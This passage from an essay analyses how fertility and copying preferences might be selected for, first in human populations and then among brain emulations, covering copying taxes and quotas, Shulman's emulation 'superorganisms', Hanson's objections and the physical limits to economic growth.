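Here f is the average number of children per woman, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation due to genes. The symbol θ, which had a different meaning in the model of working hours, is now the number of children in the average child's family. It is larger than f because more children belong to big families. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average woman has two, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would average 2.15 children per woman.

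Collins and Page used a heritability of 0.3, the middle of the published range, and a standard distribution of family sizes in which θ is always one more than f. These assumptions make fertility in countries with low birth rates rise by 0.3 children every thirty years, whatever level it starts from. They ran the UN's model to 2100 with and without this increase.

| Median forecast for the end of the century | UN method | With inherited fertility |
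|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

They put the chance that world population stops growing this century at less than 5%, assuming that no new lifestyle or technology pushes fertility down again. One of their examples is virtual reality so attractive that people deal with each other less.

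Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that a population can shrink even if fertility runs in families. In their model, some women have large families and others have small ones. Suppose a large-family woman has F daughters, a share p of them have large families too, and nobody switches in the other direction. The number of large-family women grows only if

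p × F > 1

If each woman has 1.2 daughters and 80% of them follow their mothers, p × F is 0.96. Each woman more than replaces herself, but the group shrinks by 4% a generation because too many daughters leave it.

In a second version, small-family women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters switch to large families. In the long run, about three quarters of the women are the large-family type, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% a generation. So a trait can become common through selection without making the population grow.

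Large families are also getting smaller. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility was falling in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they studied. It was also falling in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, which were divided by region, religion, education and whether the women lived in a city. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. The Institute for Family Studies' *America's Growing Religious-Secular Fertility Divide* estimates that religious Americans would need about 2.4 children each to make up for people leaving religion.

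Parents seem to pass on family size less reliably than Collins and Page assumed. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that people have about 4% more children for each additional sibling. For someone who would otherwise have two children, that is 0.08 of a child per sibling, whereas the equation with a heritability of 0.3 implies 0.3.

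The link could get stronger, however. Vogl's *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* found, in data from 40 developing countries, that the link breaks down when birth rates begin to fall and strengthens again later. Some groups also pass on large families reliably. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, the Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to about 280,000 in 2013, which means they doubled roughly every 16 years.

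Whether selection for growth would work depends largely on how often new reasons for having small families appear. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews a model by Kolk and colleagues in which people inherit a preference for large or small families but can copy a lifestyle from anyone. If children's preferences are close to their parents', large families eventually become the norm unless new small-family lifestyles keep appearing. So far, such lifestyles seem to have kept appearing. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that where women's lifetime number of children has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered.

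Arenberg and colleagues have the better evidence about the next few generations. It is less useful for predicting the distant future, because a group like the Amish could stay small for a long time and still become the majority.

### Why copies would follow their originals more closely

A new copy of an emulation wants exactly what its original wants, so in the terms of Arenberg and colleagues' model, p starts at 1. It can fall later as copies live through different things. Suppose every willing mind makes one copy a month, and then a share d of the willing minds lose interest in copying. Each month their number is multiplied by

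2 × (1 − d)

A line of emulations that doubles every month keeps growing as long as fewer than half its members lose interest each month. A human group with 1.2 daughters per woman shrinks if it loses more than one daughter in six. But a line of emulations that grows by only 1% a year shrinks if more than about 1% of its members lose interest each year.

A clan could also avoid a gradual build-up of changes by making every new copy from the same archived founder, who is as keen on being copied as she was when she was saved. Such changes can build up over human generations because people inherit their grandparents' traits only through their parents.

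The drawback is that the founder knows nothing about what has happened since. A clan of lawyers would have to choose between a founder who wants copies but knows only old law and a recent copy who knows the new law but may no longer want copies. The clan could retrain the founder, but she would need more retraining the faster the law changed, and the training might change her mind too.

Exact copies also share the same weaknesses. If one member of a clan gave up work to live in a very pleasant virtual world, most of the others would probably be tempted to do the same. An entire clan might adopt a new lifestyle that only a tenth of a human town would. Selection for growth would then have to start again from clans that found the virtual world boring.

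### More minds without more growth

Even if wanting copies is passed on perfectly, selection for copies can end growth in output per head. *Natural selection and the collapse of economic growth* (Collins, 2011) describes a simulation based on an existing model of the Industrial Revolution. In that model, some parents prefer a few well-educated children and others prefer many less-educated children. While everyone is poor, the parents who educate their children gradually become more common, until technology takes off.

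Collins and his colleagues added a few people who cared very little about education. For the first 70 to 80 generations, these people made no visible difference. But once the economy had taken off, they had the most surviving children, because they spent the least on each. They eventually made up more than 90% of the population, and technological progress fell to zero. The population kept growing for about 150 generations until everyone was back at subsistence, and the economy never took off again.

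Collins suggests that the model may be missing something important, or that modern growth may be temporary. At least one part of the model doesn't apply to emulations. Copies start out trained, so a clan doesn't have to choose between many copies and educated ones.

A clan of emulated minds has to choose between spending on copies and spending on research. Inventors keep only part of the benefit of their inventions, so a clan that pays for research will lose ground to clans that buy copies or factories, unless it can keep its inventions secret or owns most of the economy. Selection would therefore favour the desire to expand more reliably than the desire to invent.

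### Quotas and taxes on copying

A government could make copying less attractive by taxing it. In the earlier example, emulated lawyers keep multiplying until there are 10,000 times as many as at the start and their wage has fallen from 100 times their running cost to the running cost itself. If the government charged every running lawyer a yearly tax equal to her running cost, copying would stop at 2,500 times the original number, when the wage is twice the running cost.

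If the government shared the revenue equally among the original lawyers, each would receive 2,500 times the running cost every year, or 25 times her original wage. The total revenue is the most the profession could have earned above its costs if all its members had agreed to limit their numbers. The tax would make the final population smaller, but the lawyers who multiply would still be the ones willing to live on the least after tax.

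A quota can stop selection on numbers altogether. If every family may grow by at most 3% a year, families that want more copies can't outgrow those that use their full allowance. But if families can sell their allowances, those that most want to grow will buy them and grow faster, although the sellers will be paid.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, proposed a more elaborate scheme. All the copies of one person would count as a single "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes and a basic income. A unit could make as many copies as it liked but would have to support them itself, so reckless copying would impoverish only that unit. Because the number of votes is fixed, copying wouldn't win elections either, which removes one of the historian's reasons for wanting copies. Copies that wanted to form their own unit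 would need a place in a yearly quota, set by the growth of the economy, and could wait in storage until one came up.

Other commenters raised three objections. Copies change, and one that has become a different person should presumably be free to leave its unit. If the law lets a unit delete its members, it is hard to see how it could forbid abusing them. And units that put everything into competing might take resources from units that didn't. The proposer answered that he was assuming someone had a monopoly on force, and another commenter replied that any system is feasible on that assumption.

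Even a well-enforced national law applies in only one country. Like Hanson on zoning laws, Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that a country that regulated its emulations could quickly fall behind one that didn't. The regulating country might then repeal its law to keep up, or its rival might become strong enough to impose the change by force.

### Getting richer with a smaller share

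Minds that don't want to compete may not need to stop others from growing. *Superintelligence 18* argues that biological humans would do quite well among emulations if they own some capital, keep most of it safe from theft and trickery, and don't multiply too much. The same should be true of contented emulations. The wealth of Hanson's "rich but marginalized lineage", for example, can grow even as its share of all wealth shrinks.

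Suppose the historian owns 10 of the economy's 1,000 units of compute. Her holdings grow by 10% a year, and the whole economy grows by 30%.

| Years | Her holdings | The economy | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 26 | 13,800 | 0.19% |
| 20 | 67 | 190,000 | 0.035% |
| 40 | 453 | 36 million | 0.0013% |

After forty years, she has 45 times what she needs for Rome, and it does her no harm that others have far more.

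Her smaller share matters if she has to buy something in fixed supply. Suppose there are 1,000 sites with cheap power, and everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth renting them. At first she can afford ten sites. After twenty years she can afford about a third of one, even though she can buy nearly seven times as much of anything that factories can make. If she had bought the ten sites at the start, rising rents would have made her richer. A contented mind would therefore do better to own its power supply than to rent it.

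It also matters if her safety depends on how much she can spend on defence compared with a rival, as in the contest where a growing neighbour reduced her chance of survival to 3%. And it matters if clans with more money or votes can change the law that protects her.

The danger of robbery is probably greatest partway through the decline. When contented minds own half of everything, others have a lot to gain by robbing them, but the contented minds can pay for a strong defence. When they own a millionth, they can't defend themselves, but dividing up their property would make everyone else only 0.0001% richer, too little to justify frightening every other owner. At 5%, they may own enough to be worth robbing but too little to defend themselves.

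Finally, she can get richer with a shrinking share of total wealth only while that total grows. If it stops growing, a shrinking share makes her poorer.

### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman thinks emulations might end this competition themselves. He expects some of them to form "superorganisms", groups of related copies each willing to die for the group's aims.

Such a group could get much more work out of its hardware. It would save a copy of a worker when she was most alert, run a new copy from it for each short job, then delete that copy and reuse the hardware for the next job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest. Most people would resist being deleted, so groups whose members accept it would outbid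 everyone else for hardware.

Some people might already accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that you would survive, and slightly fewer thought you would die. Other people might regard deletion as death but accept it, as a soldier might accept death, knowing that a copy of them would carry on their work.

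Regularly deleting copies would also prevent drift. If a group soon replaces each copy with a fresh one from the same file, no copy has time to change its mind. The group could staff a whole army or police force with officials who agree with each other, and even assign one to watch each of the other residents.

Two rival groups could use such officials to enforce a treaty. Shulman imagines inspection teams that contain copies from both sides, running in a program whose code anyone can read. The teams could send only short public messages, so that nobody could hide military secrets in them. They would regularly return to their saved state and forget what they had seen, but any member could report a violation. A country could then let foreign inspectors look at everything without revealing to its enemies where to attack.

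If enough groups joined a system like this, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one highest decision-maker able to prevent challenges to itself. That decision-maker could be a dictator, a democracy, or a set of rules with effective enforcement. It could impose a quota on copying without the risk that a rival country would undermine the quota.

Shulman thinks superorganisms would have good reason to build one. Without one, each would have to adopt any change to its members' minds that raised output, even at the risk of madness or altered values, because groups that refused would fall behind. He warns that they would have to finish building it before colonists scattered through space, beyond the reach of any treaty. By then, competition might already have produced minds whose values humans would find repugnant.

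A singleton also might not want growth to stop. In Shulman's account, the groups that create it have just won a contest to be the most productive. They might value expansion for its own sake, or want as many copies of themselves as possible. Ending selection would preserve whatever values they held at the time. If they wanted growth, the singleton would keep the economy growing even without competitors, and nobody who wanted to rest could vote it out or leave.

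### Hanson's doubts about shared values

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder than Shulman supposes, especially in large groups. Values differ less among the parts of one brain than among the members of a family, and less within a firm than within a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to change too, and finding and removing the differences can take a lot of work.

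Constantly restarting everyone from one file would avoid this, but copies that learn different jobs may have no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The group would then have to use copies of one worker who was fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also expects less innovation. He adds that evolution and culture have long pushed humans to be loyal team members, so making them still more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

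He also thinks emulations could get most of Shulman's gains through ordinary contracts. Before an operator makes a copy, the original could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer pay for itself. People who can accept such terms calmly are easier to find than people devoted to a superorganism. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and they could easily apply the same rights among their own members. In his view, Shulman has at most shown that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours, not that one would cover the world.

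Hanson seems right that competition alone wouldn't produce a single mind-like group that runs everything. But inspection teams don't need shared values, because each side's inspectors remain loyal to their own side, and each side trusts only its own copies. If emulations can build a sealed program that neither side can tamper with, they could agree to limit copying while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Whether anyone can build such a program is an open question, and an undetected cheat that doubled every month would soon be large.

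### How long growth can last

Physical limits will eventually stop growth if nobody stops it first. *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* starts from Karnofsky's calculation that another 8,200 years of 2% growth would require every atom in the galaxy to support more than one economy the size of today's.

Some readers objected that people might keep finding better uses for the same atoms. Hanson made a similar point when he said he knew of no limit to the value of an atom. In reply, Karnofsky asks us to imagine a single second so good that it is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Next, imagine a whole year of such seconds, and suppose that every atom in the galaxy is a person living through that year. At 2% growth, the economy would be worth more than this after about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in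 a year.)

He admits that this doesn't prove that growth must stop. But nobody has a good reason to expect a trend that is a couple of hundred years old to continue for another 10,000. He thinks it more likely that our descendants would learn how to arrange matter to produce what they value, and then quickly approach the limit. Emulations could approach it very quickly, since an economy that doubled every month would pass Karnofsky's galaxy of perfect years in less than 22 years.

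An endless universe would do little to sustain growth, because nobody can travel faster than light. If colonists spread out in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of the time since they left, so after t years its annual growth rate is 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand.

Competition to colonise space would still reward speed. As Shulman describes it, Hanson argued in an unpublished 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that if colonists compete for new territory, selection favours those who use almost everything they find to launch the next wave of ships, leaving little for lives worth living. Suppose one group travels at 10% of the speed of light and another at 11%. The faster group reaches a star 1,000 light years away about 900 years earlier and can use up the resources there.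 A group that stopped at each star to build virtual Romes would find that others had already claimed the stars ahead.

### When there is nothing left to expand into

Behind the frontier, all the matter and energy would have owners, so a clan could gain only by getting resources from other clans or using its own better. A clan that kept building factories it had no use for would waste energy and fall behind. Selection would favor clans that ran the most copies or did the most work per unit of energy, lost the fewest members to accidents, and kept what they owned. This resembles Hansson and Stuart's equilibrium, in which the population is as large as its resources can support.

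How people lived in such a world would depend largely on who owned the energy. If minds had to rent it, those willing to live on the least would outbid the rest, and the historian would have to stop spending energy on Rome. If each mind owned a supply that nobody could take, it could spend the energy on whatever it liked, and each family's share would stay the same for as long as the energy lasted.

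The wish to expand might survive long after it stopped being useful. A clan would need very few resources to keep a founder in its archive who had loved settling new stars. If a neighbouring clan died out and left its star unguarded, a clan that still had such a founder would be the most likely to claim it.
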